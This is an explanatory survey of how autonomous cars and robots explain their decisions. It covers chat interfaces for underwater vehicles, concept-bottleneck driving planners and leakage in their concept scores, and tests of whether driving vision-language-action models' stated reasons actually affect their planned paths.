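Operators of underwater vehicles need to ask questions because they cannot watch the vehicle. Hastie and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh worked with the company SeeByte to build them a chat interface. *MIRIAM* (2018) describes the system, which answered typed questions about a vehicle's status, objectives, progress and faults. The system also sent unprompted warnings, for example about a low battery.

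In *Keep Me in the Loop* (2018), Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested the chat on 16 people who had worked on SeeByte's existing map display. They followed a simulated mission at eight times normal speed. The researchers paused it at intervals and asked eight questions about what was happening and what would happen next. Participants used the chat for 6.3 of their answers on average and the map for 3.9, sometimes combining the two. Those who relied more on the chat answered more questions correctly. But everyone had both tools and chose freely which to use, so the study cannot show that the chat caused the better answers.

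A later version also handled "why" and "why not" questions. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) had an expert watch recordings of missions and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud. They turned these comments into a decision tree, which the software compared with the latest mission data to find possible reasons. In one exchange, an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. The system offers two reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle is surfacing for a GPS fix, or it is moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again after the vehicle has reached its survey area, the system gives the GPS fix as the reason with high confidence.

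These explanations are post hoc because the software that controlled the vehicle never used the expert's tree. The method works even when nobody can read the vehicle's decision model, but an answer can be plausible and wrong. Few researchers check for this kind of error. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots interpret each other's beliefs and intentions. None examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning.

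Chiyah Garcia and colleagues compared three styles of answer with 21 specialists in underwater vehicles, seven for each style. Specialists who received brief answers listing all the possible reasons rated the improvement in their understanding highest, at 5.86 out of 7, compared with 5.31 for all reasons in detail and 5.0 for a single detailed reason. When new data changed the most likely reason, the system appeared to switch explanations for people who had seen only one. The ratings measure how much people felt they had learned, and the groups were very small.

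Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018), in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, also tested the interface in a Scottish sea loch, where an operator on shore questioned a real vehicle during a survey. The data travelled by sound through the water to a small surface boat, which passed them on by Wi-Fi. The chat reported the mission's plan and objectives correctly but not the vehicle's position, because the real vehicle's messages were formatted differently from the simulator's. Operators could use the chat only to ask for information and had to give commands through the map display.

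The team later extended the system to drones and ground robots and tried giving it a robotic face. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie wrote that the system's explanations had "marginally improved" operators' mental models.

### Knowing what to ask, and having time to ask it

Even the specialists who tried the underwater chat had trouble with wording. The system answered 86% of questions appropriately, or 79% when the researchers included misspelt questions and ones outside its scope. One participant found it hard to rephrase a question after it had failed. Another asked what a "general electric fault" was, and the system could not explain it. Language models make it easier to handle questions phrased in different ways, as on the wheelchair robot, but the person still has to notice that something needs explaining.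 A driver has no reason to ask during a silent failure, because the car seems to be behaving normally.

An agent can offer some explanations without being asked. The software that Wang and colleagues designed for their kitchen robot keeps a list of the actions a user expects to follow each action. If the next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. For example, if a user asked the robot to clear cups from a table and it went to the dishwasher first, it would explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going to open the door. But the list records only which action follows which. Braking often follows driving, so a car with such a list would probably have stopped at the cone without explaining why.

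Time also limits what a supervisor can ask. During an underwater survey, there may be minutes for a question, a follow-up and a second answer. A safety driver who has to take over doesn't have time to finish asking why the car is not braking. Answers therefore help the driver mainly between runs, when there is time to work out which alternative action to ask about and to challenge the reply.

The planner in the car at the cone is a neural network, and it has no written goals, conditions or preferences for software to collect into an answer.

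## Reading a neural planner through named concepts

The planner in the car that stopped at the cone learned from 80 hours of driving by human experts. Training adjusted the numbers inside a neural network until it gave its highest rewards to trajectories like the experts' own. The planner therefore has no tree of drives to light up on a screen. A program could display the network's numbers as they change, but a viewer would not know what any of them meant.

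The network passes information from one layer to the next as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that together describe a situation. One number may respond to several unrelated features of the scene, and several numbers may jointly represent one feature. An explanation therefore has to translate embeddings into terms a person knows.

### Why heat maps can mislead

A *heat map* colours the parts of a camera image that most influenced a network's output. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) note in *Driving the Wrong Way* that developers like these maps because they are simple, but that they only show where the important features are. They do not show how the network interpreted those features. A bright patch over a parked car could mean that the network predicts the car will pull out, or that it has classified the car as the end of a queue.

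Motzkus and Bernhard drew heat maps for individual units of driving networks and found several ways the maps can be misleading. A unit may respond to the weather, the light or the layout of the whole scene, none of which has a particular place in the image. It may respond to everything except a certain object, or depend on the car's own speed, which is not in the image. In one network, the structure of the image-processing layers also produced strong colouring in the middle of the heat maps, which could hide the real signal.

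Some developers instead display *attention weights*, the numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites several studies showing that these weights do not, in general, faithfully reflect how a model reaches its decision.

Both kinds of picture are post hoc explanations. A heat map would have had a further problem at the cone, because the planner there never processes the camera image. A map drawn over that image could at best have explained perception.

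### How CW-Net ranks trajectories

Kenny and colleagues put named concepts inside the planner, just before it makes its choice. Their system is called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and it selects a trajectory in five steps:

1. A scene encoder, H, turns the list of objects into an embedding, h.
2. A generator, G, proposes 146 candidate trajectories. Of these, 143 are smooth paths to set points along the route, and the other three come from a network that predicts how traffic will move.
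3. A second encoder, E, combines h with each candidate. The result is one embedding per trajectory, which describes that path in that scene.
4. A classifier, C, turns each of these embeddings into a score for every concept.
5. A reward layer, R′, turns each set of concept scores into a single reward, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest one.

The original planner had no fourth step, and its reward layer, R, worked directly on the embeddings from E. CW-Net replaces R with C and R′. In symbols, the chosen trajectory is

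τ̂ = arg max R′(C(E(h, τ))), with τ ranging over the 146 candidates,

where "arg max" means the candidate for which the reward is highest. R′ has no access to the objects or the embeddings. If two trajectories had identical concept scores, it would have to give them identical rewards.

The scores belong to a trajectory in a scene, so one scene produces 146 sets of them. The dashboard shows only the set for the chosen trajectory, as percentages. This makes the display easy to misread, as an invented example with two candidates and two concepts shows. One concept is "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV), and the other is STRAIGHT, for driving straight ahead. Suppose that the reward is simply the sum of the two scores:

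| | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| ASV | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| STRAIGHT | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The car stops, and the dashboard shows STRAIGHT at 90% and ASV at 80%. STRAIGHT made no difference to the decision, because it added 0.9 to the rewards of both the chosen and the rejected trajectory. ASV accounts for the whole gap of 0.6 between them. A driver who sees only the dashboard might conclude that STRAIGHT mattered more. To see the real reason, the driver would also need the rejected trajectory's scores, much as a contrastive explanation needs a foil, the alternative that was not chosen.

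In the real system, even both sets of scores would not show how much each concept contributed to the decision. R′ is itself a small neural network, so the effect of one concept can depend on the others. For example, ASV might matter a lot when the car is going straight and hardly at all when it is turning. Software could estimate a concept's contribution by changing its score, running R′ again and checking whether the chosen trajectory changes.

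### Training the new layers

Kenny and colleagues froze H, G and E, so training changed only C and R′. They used two datasets of driving scenarios with concept labels:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 500,000 | 3 million |
| Scenario-trajectory pairs | 73 million | 438 million |
| Direction | LEFT, RIGHT, STRAIGHT | None |
| Speed | STOP, SLOW | STOP, SLOW, FAST |
| Other road users | ASV, CLOSE | PEDESTRIAN, BIKE, FOLLOWING |
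| Places | INTERSECTION | INTERSECTION, STOP SIGN, TRAFFIC LIGHT, PUDO |

CLOSE means the car is within 3 metres of another vehicle, and PUDO means a zone where passengers get in and out. The ASV and CLOSE readings come from models trained on the first dataset, and the BIKE and PEDESTRIAN readings come from models trained on the second.

Training minimises two *losses*, numbers that measure error. The concept loss penalises C for giving a low probability to a correct label. If a scenario carries the label ASV and C gives it a probability of 0.8, the basic penalty is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.2, the penalty would be about 1.61. The trajectory loss works in the same way on the choice among the 146 candidates, and the correct answer is whichever trajectory the original planner selected. The total is the average of the two:

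L = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

An additional weighting stops common situations from dominating training. The trajectory loss rewards CW-Net for copying the original planner, so CW-Net also learns the planner's mistakes, which is useful to someone who wants to understand them.

### How well it drives and how well it recognises concepts

The team compared both planners in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. When the original planner was following a lane or slowing from high speed, it covered more than 93% of the distance that a human driver did and avoided collisions in more than 90% of runs. When starting from a standstill, it covered only 74% of the human distance and avoided collisions in 81% of runs. CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure.

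C was much less successful at recognising concepts. On scenarios held back from training, the averages across the concepts were:

| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | Share of all answers that were right |
| Precision | 23% | Share of reported concepts that were really present |
| Recall | 77% | Share of present concepts that C reported |
| F1 score | 0.31 | Combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1 |

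C thus missed fairly few concepts but reported many that were absent. F1 scores varied widely between concepts, with SLOW reaching 0.82 and BIKE, for cyclists, close to zero. A precision of 23% does not support the claim in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the large dataset enabled CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

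Kenny and colleagues expect the low scores to improve with better-trained planners, which would separate more concepts without help and make them easier for C to tell apart. They also argue that a concept the planner cannot separate is often the most informative. If the planner's embeddings barely distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, C will fail to tell them apart, and the same weakness may explain why the car drives through a red light.

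The BIKE reading fits this second argument. The planner received no data on cyclists, so nothing in its embeddings could have raised the score, and a reading below 1% next to a visible cyclist was a warning. But a low score can also occur because C learned the concept badly from too few examples, even though the embeddings contain what it needs. On the test track, only a later analysis established that the planner lacked the input. And a concept with an F1 score near zero gives a low reading almost everywhere, so the driver learns very little from it after the first time.

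A false alarm can still explain what the car does, as with the cone, but only where R′ uses the scores.

The CLOSE readings came from the parallel, post hoc variant, in which the entire original planner stays frozen and keeps its own reward layer. A false reading of CLOSE may therefore be an error in C alone. CLOSE also needed a much higher threshold than ASV. In a later study, the team counted ASV as active from 50% but CLOSE only from 94%, based on test-track data. A driver who saw CLOSE at 80% would probably have thought it was clearly active, even though it was below the threshold.

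### What causal faithfulness guarantees

Kenny told MIT News that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The architecture of the main version of CW-Net guarantees that the concept scores determine the ranking, but not that the scores match the scene, as the missing vehicle at the cone showed. An accurate score may also have no effect on the choice, as with STRAIGHT in the invented example, where the car was going straight.

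The guarantee also covers only the ranking of the 146 candidates, which G proposes without using any concepts. If none of them leads around an obstacle, the car may stop for lack of a better option, and the concept scores would not show this. A backup safety system can also override the chosen trajectory, as it did for the cyclist.

It is harder to tell whether a score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" contains only information about stopped vehicles. If it also contains other information, the score caused the decision, but its name does not fully describe the cause.

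### Information hidden in concept scores

Machine-learning researchers call a network like CW-Net a *concept bottleneck* because its last step receives only the concept scores. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object that even a score that predicts a concept well can pass other information to the last step, a problem known as *information leakage*.

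*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses a small artificial task in which the right answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. When the first concept is absent, scores of 0.05 and 0.3 for it would both count as "absent", so a model can learn to give 0.05 when the second concept is also absent and 0.3 when it is present. The first concept's score then reveals the final answer and is still as accurate as before.

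The hidden information can be unrelated to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classified people as male or female and stored the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here y is the final answer, c is the true value of the concept, and ĉ is the model's score for it. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The result is above zero if the score gives more information about the answer than the true concept does.

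Leakage can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both scored 100% on the concepts and on the final task. When the team replaced each model's concept scores with the true values, one model stayed as accurate as before, but the other fell 67 percentage points below what was achievable with the true concepts. It had relied on information that the true values did not contain.

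They identify four main causes of leakage, and at least two apply to CW-Net:

- **Too few concepts for the task.** Eight or ten concepts cannot describe everything that matters in traffic. When the team removed concepts from its datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 kinds of model.
- **Scores finer than the labels.** The labels are yes or no, but the scores are continuous. Kenny and colleagues describe the input to R′ as *logits*, unbounded numbers from which the display's percentages are calculated. Logits of 6 and 9 would both appear as 100%, yet R′ could treat them differently.
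- **Weak training on the concepts.** CW-Net gives the concept and trajectory losses equal weight, which is hard to compare with the weightings in other experiments.
- **A last step too simple for the task.** This is the least likely cause here, because R′ is a neural network and can combine concepts in complicated ways.

If the concept scores were only yes or no, a model trained on the first dataset could distinguish at most 48 types of trajectory (three directions, times two speeds, times the eight combinations of ASV, CLOSE and INTERSECTION), so some of the 146 candidates would always tie. Yet CW-Net drove almost exactly like the original planner, so it probably used differences between scores that a driver would read as the same answer. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as information that helps to predict the outcome and is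 present in the soft scores but not in hard yes-or-no values.

The surest way to keep the scores from carrying extra information is to pass on only hard values and train the last step on the true concept labels. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls such separate training an independent bottleneck. A planner built this way would be easy to understand, but with eight concepts it would presumably drive badly. Almudévar and colleagues propose a milder remedy, which adds a term to the loss that pushes each part of the bottleneck to keep only information relevant to its own concept.

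Kenny and colleagues evaluated CW-Net's driving and its concept accuracy, but neither result measures leakage. Researchers could test for leakage by retraining CW-Net with the concept labels shuffled among the scenarios, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) did with image classifiers. Shuffled labels carry no information about the input, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance. One existing design, whose last step uses continuous concept scores, still did much better than chance.

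A good leakage score is not sufficient either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs. One had almost no leakage (0.0017, against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others) because it predicted its answers from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Does leakage make the explanation useless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. To make the leakage harmless, the model should keep the additional information separate from the part of each score that represents the concept. A person can then correct the concept and get a sensible change in the result.

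One experiment used a model that identifies bird species from 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga trained it with an extra penalty for errors it made when all the named concepts had their correct values. The model classified 73% of the birds correctly, against 48% for a model without leakage, and recognised the concepts about equally well. Its accuracy also improved when a person corrected its concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs it weighted most heavily were also in the top five for the model without leakage, which is about as many as two models without leakage share. Without the extra penalty, the overlap fell to two.

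Parisini and colleagues take a stricter view, advising developers to conclude that a task does not suit a concept-based model if the available concepts cannot predict the outcome. They also warn that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak.

For a driving supervisor, Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is stronger, at least about the need for leakage. A car shouldn't drive worse just to make its display complete, and a partial explanation can still point the driver to the likely cause. The recorded drives are also encouraging, because the car tended to slow down when ASV rose above 50%, which is the effect its name suggests.

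But the bird experiment also shows that leakage is harmless only with special training, and the published description of CW-Net's training does not mention training R′ on corrected concept scores. If an engineer set ASV to zero at the cone, the car might drive on, or it might behave unexpectedly because the change also erased hidden information about the path. Kenny and colleagues tested their explanations by changing the scene, not the scores, so their results do not show which would happen.

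*Prism* (2026) directly tests whether concepts influence the moves of agents that play the board game Go through a concept bottleneck. The first test replaced the agent's concept with each of five others in 500 positions, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of cases. In the second, the agent played random moves whenever a particular concept was active. For a concept active in 15% of positions, this cut the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 52%, but for most other concepts it had little effect. These results show that the concepts influence the moves, but not whether a person can understand them. The most important concept is labelled only C16.

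### Making the last step readable

CW-Net's concepts have names, but another neural network combines them. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a decision tree to choose the next skill, such as opening a microwave, for a robot that handles household objects. Each branch of the tree compares one concept score with a threshold, and the path to the chosen skill is the explanation.

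In one example, a robot has put bread into a microwave and should close the door, but the system selects "open the door". The path through the tree shows that the score for "bread inside microwave" is 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578, so the tree continues as if the bread were still outside. When the researchers set the score to 1, the output changed to closing the door. A percentage display would have hidden this fault, because a person who read "bread inside microwave: 56%" would assume that the robot was treating the bread as inside.

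The readable tree did not make the system less accurate overall. Wen and colleagues measured how much of a task it completed before its first wrong choice, and compared the tree with a weighted sum of the same concept scores:

| Task | Decision tree | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Put away fruit and snacks | 95% | 100% |
| Heat bread | 85% | 80% |
| Prepare a cola | 95% | 87% |
| Brew coffee | 37% | 18% |

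The coffee result varied widely between training runs, and neither method is good enough to use for that task. The tree is also more prone to leakage than it looks, because Wen and colleagues trained the concept scores partly to predict the right skill, which can lead the network to store extra information in them.

These figures depend on the robot keeping its concept scores from the previous step. Without those scores, the tree completed only 36% of the bread task, because the same picture can call for different skills depending on what the robot has just done. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier concept bottlenecks in driving for using fixed concepts and not modeling changes over time. A tree is also unlikely to be able to replace R′ in a car, because choosing one of a few skills takes far fewer distinctions than ranking 146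 trajectories, some of which may differ only slightly.

### Finding concepts without labels

CW-Net needs labelled examples of every concept, and somebody has to decide in advance which concepts matter. Motzkus and Bernhard instead used software to find the concepts. They worked with networks that turn camera images directly into scores for candidate trajectories, and inserted a *sparse autoencoder* just before the scoring step. This small network rewrites each embedding as a combination of learned patterns. The version they chose had 256 patterns, of which at most 64 could be active at once. People then name a pattern by looking at the scenes that activate it most.

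The method separates how active a pattern is from how it affected the network's choice. In one scene, a pattern for the yellow markings at left turns was highly active because the car could have turned left, but its contribution to the chosen trajectory was negative because the car was going straight. A display that listed only the most active patterns would have wrongly presented the markings as a reason for going straight.

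It also showed that a pattern for a car close ahead influenced the network's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights. This is questionable because the score would then depend partly on whether another car was present.

Because the scoring step uses the rewritten embedding, engineers can switch a pattern off and measure the effect. Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three patterns that lowered several scores or were closely related to one that did. On a benchmark of recorded driving scenes, the overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59. The car stayed within the drivable area more often and caused fewer collisions, but made less progress. The original network had scored 0.52 without the autoencoder, so the improvement over it was smaller.

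They chose the three patterns for their influence, not their meaning. That is enough for an engineer repairing a network, but a driver needs the patterns to have names, and Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge that not every pattern corresponds to a well-defined concept. Someone also has to name the patterns before the drive by studying many scenes.

Choosing concepts in advance avoids that work but limits what a display can show. Neither of CW-Net's lists includes traffic cones, so if the cone had made the car stop, the dashboard could not have shown it as the cause.

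## Reasons stated in words by driving and robot models

A model that generates sentences can name anything it has learned a word for, such as a traffic cone, without a fixed list of concepts. One NVIDIA driving model gave construction barricades on the left of its lane as the reason for moving right. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) present this explanation as a case in which the stated reason did not reflect how the model chose its path.

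A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a neural network that takes camera images and written instructions and produces text and movement. This text may be a single sentence or several rounds of questions and answers about the scene. The text is easy to read, but whether it explains the movement depends on how the network connects the two.

### From images to a sentence and a trajectory

Researchers have tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo models more closely than most. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how they work:

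1. A language model that can process images takes in the camera pictures, a written prompt and the car's recent motion.
2. It generates a short text, one word or part of a word at a time, that links a driving decision to its causes. An example is stopping to yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk. NVIDIA calls this text a Chain of Causation.
3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into accelerations and curvatures, which determine the trajectory.

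The action expert uses the language model's intermediate results for everything processed so far, including the images and the text. Alpamayo's text can therefore influence the path, but unlike CW-Net's concept scores, it is not the only input, and the images can determine the path without it.

Driving models learn to state reasons by imitating labels on recorded drives. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video segments, partly by hand and partly with software. Each label combines decisions from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lanes, with causes described in free text. The causes must be visible before the decision, because labels in earlier datasets sometimes attributed an action to something that happened later in the video.

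Even careful labels are inferences about why a human driver acted. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead takes its training sentences from the internal record of a rule-based planner, including the constraints, safety checks and scores behind each choice. These sentences accurately describe the planner, but a network that learns to imitate both the sentences and the planner's paths could still compute the paths differently.

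### Three ways to connect words and movement

Alpamayo generates text before the action and feeds it into the part that chooses the path. AutoVLA, another driving model, links the two more directly by generating words and then movement codes in a single sequence. With this design, the text can be a cause of the action, and a false statement in it can warn supervisors of a bad decision, but they cannot tell from the text how much it contributed to the action.

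Other models produce text and actions in parallel. OmniDrive's planning component, for example, does not receive the text the model generates. A sentence about a stopped truck is therefore some evidence that the network detected a truck, but not evidence that the truck affected the path. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive from their experiments because editing its text could not have changed its driving.

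A second model can also describe the action afterwards. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, has a labelling mode that takes a recorded drive, by default including the path the car went on to follow, and generates a reason for what the car did. The description may mention something that a person overlooked. But the second model has no access to the network that drove the car, so it can only give a plausible reason. For the stop at the cone, it might well have named the cone, as the safety driver did.

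The same network can produce text in more than one of these ways. Alpamayo 2 Super produces a sentence with the trajectory, but developers can also ask it why the car should slow down. In NVIDIA's example code, the model answers that question in a separate run from the one that generates the trajectory, so the answer is a post hoc explanation, unlike the sentence that comes with the trajectory.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that generating text before the action can make stronger VLA models perform worse, and compares this with choosing the action first and explaining it afterwards. When the text came first, intervening on it showed that it strongly influenced the decision. When the explanation comes after the action, errors in it can't affect the choice, but it also can't be the cause of that choice.

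### What current systems show, and how quickly

The driving model Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a sentence and a trajectory on a powerful NVIDIA graphics processor, and 70 of those milliseconds are spent on the text. In an NVIDIA test, the model drove a car in city traffic without human intervention. At one junction, the text described the car slowing for a red light, waiting, and then turning when the light changed to green.

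The sentence is ready about 9 milliseconds before the trajectory, so a person has no time to read it before the car acts. At full speed, the model could generate about ten sentences a second, while a person needs several seconds to read one of 16 words. Consecutive sentences can also conflict. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *VLADriveBench* that Alpamayo's text sometimes switches between turning left and turning right from one step to the next. A supervisor may therefore read a reason that the model has already replaced.

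Alpamayo 2 Super provides more to inspect. It can use up to seven cameras and produces

- a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds,
- a sentence giving the reason,
- a summary of the plan, such as "yield" or "change lanes", and
- answers to questions, with boxes around the objects they refer to.

A developer can compare these outputs to find out whether a failure began in perception, in the stated reasoning or in the choice of movement. NVIDIA's simulator can show the reasons over the video of the drive.

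The model has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports that it uses more than 70 gigabytes of memory at its peak on a data-centre processor. NVIDIA intends it mainly as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) likewise presents larger models as a foundation for models that fit a car's computing and latency limits. If the large model explains a small model's action, the explanation comes from a network that did not choose that action.

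In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo from cars to robot navigation, with models meant to account for the robot's task and surroundings.

### How to test whether the words matter

The basic way to check whether the text affects the planned path is the counterfactual test from the traffic cone example. Researchers keep the images the same, change the text, and measure how far the path moves. They also need to measure how far it moves when the text is reworded but keeps its meaning, because a network can react to wording alone.

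Suppose a van is blocking the right side of a lane, and a driving model generates "Move left to pass the van". In this invented example, the researchers try three changes:

| Change | Where the planned path ends | Distance from the original endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m left of centre | – |
| Same meaning in different words | 0.9 m left | 0.1 m |
| "Move right to pass the van" | 0.7 m left | 0.3 m |
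| Original text, but blank camera images | 1.0 m right | 2.0 m |

Changing the text's meaning moved the path by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 metres, a tenth as far as blanking the cameras did. The text had some influence, but the car would still pass the van on the left when the instruction in the text was to go right.

The researchers can also erase the van from the images and rerun the whole model. If the new text no longer mentions a van and the path stays in the centre, both outputs depended on the van. If the text changes but the path still bends left, something else caused the bend.

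### What happened when researchers changed the text

Manalu and colleagues carried out both kinds of test. They edited the texts of four driving models on recorded scenes, using 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 events from another. The table gives the average movement of the path beyond the effect of mere rewording, as a percentage of the effect of blank cameras:

| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
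|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with dots | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision with a standard sentence | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |

The ORION figures come from the first dataset and the others from the second. AutoVLA and ORION responded more when normal text was absent than when its meaning changed. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, but the effect was less than a fifth of that of blanking the cameras.

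Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text made almost no difference, but contradicting it did. The original text probably repeated what the images already implied, so the model did not need it. A test that only deleted text would have missed the text's influence.

For the second test, the team erased the object named in the text from the camera images, along with its shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The new texts consistently stopped citing the missing object, evidence that the models base their statements on the images. But the path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from moving right around a truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed about the same.

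The team also compared unedited texts with their accompanying paths. When Alpamayo 1.5's text gave a direction, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. For Alpamayo-R1, the figure was 59 of 121. These figures may exaggerate the mismatch, because the team looked only at where the path ended. Many of the movements in Alpamayo's vocabulary are brief shifts around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its original position. Such a path could follow the text and still end on either side.

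AutoVLA's path matched the direction stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes on the first dataset, but rewriting the text had little effect on the path. The two apparently agree because both depend on the same images, so agreement alone doesn't show that the text influenced the path.

### The same models in a simulator

Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, found a similar contrast in a driving simulator. ORION's text agreed with its changes of speed in at least 74% of cases in every situation they tested. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% when it approached a car blocking its lane, partly because its text still gave braking as the action after it had slowed down. A supervisor comparing the texts with the driving would have found ORION's text more believable.

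Replacing the text, however, did change the planned path. On an empty road, inserting a false reason to brake for a car shortened Alpamayo 1.5's planned path over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres on average. The effect built up as the simulated car drove, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did without the false text. Inserting a reason to accelerate lengthened the planned path slightly. As a check on the method, the researchers reinserted the model's own text, and the plan did not change.

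ORION also braked more when the team inserted text from a moment when it had braked. But shuffling the words of that text had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice as much. The text influenced the path through some learned pattern unrelated to its meaning, so it did not explain the braking.

If a model's text affects its driving, false text can be dangerous. The team tested Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian near the kerb, continuously inserting text that said the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane. It always stopped when the model used its own text. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the false text had no effect, presumably because the obstacle was so prominent in the images.

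The more a network's text affects the path it plans, the better the text explains the action. But an error in the text can then do more harm, including causing a crash.

Manalu and colleagues call the connection between text and driving weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly causal. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions, since both found that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5 but has little or no consistent effect on ORION. The effect of text looks small when compared with the effect of blanking every camera, which is a very drastic change. Testing in a simulator probably makes it look large, because Alpamayo was trained on real images and may rely more on text when the images are unfamiliar. In real traffic, the text is probably one of several influences and matters most when the visual evidence is faint.

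### Other evidence from cars and robots

In *Lost in Fog* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj degraded the camera images of 1,996 drives in eight ways, such as adding noise or changing the brightness. When this changed Alpamayo-R1's explanation, the model's planned path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. The study proposes using a changed explanation as an alarm. However, bad images could alter the explanation and the path independently, and a car on the road has no clean copy of the images for comparison.

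A model can also answer questions about causes correctly but drive in a way that doesn't reflect those answers. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) distinguish objects that affect the car now from objects that could soon affect it and objects that are merely visible. At a green light, these might be the light, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing and a parked car. They tested ten driving models and three general ones on these distinctions and on what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. The models' accuracy on the questions did not correlate with their accuracy in predicting how the car's path should change.

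Text has had a larger effect in some robot tasks. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot, and found that it failed more often when the objects named in its instructions were swapped. Giving the model the text it had generated for the correct instruction, while leaving the wrong instruction in place, recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. The effect appeared mainly in tasks where only language determined the goal. In such tasks, the robot cannot tell from an image of the table which object to move, whereas a driver can usually get most of the necessary information from an image of the road.

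*Do What You Say* (2025) describes robot models whose written plans are often correct but whose movements do not follow them, and proposes checking the movements against the plan during operation. This check is harder for cars because, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out, the text usually refers to things in the scene, such as a vehicle to yield to, while the trajectory is only a series of positions. The software has to work out which paths would count as yielding to that vehicle.

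### Training the words and the path to agree

NVIDIA's experiments with a small version of Alpamayo-R1 show that reasons can become less informative about the vehicle's movement even as their text is graded higher. Training that rewarded only the quality of the text raised the text's grade from 3.1 to 4.5, but lowered the score for consistency between text and movement from 0.62 to 0.53. When the team also rewarded consistency, that score rose to 0.85 and the text kept its higher grade.

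Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a model could compute its path without using its text and still generate a text that fits, so a match between the two doesn't prove that the text influenced the path. They had a person compare the texts of two Alpamayo versions, before and after additional training, in 200 scenes. The training often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

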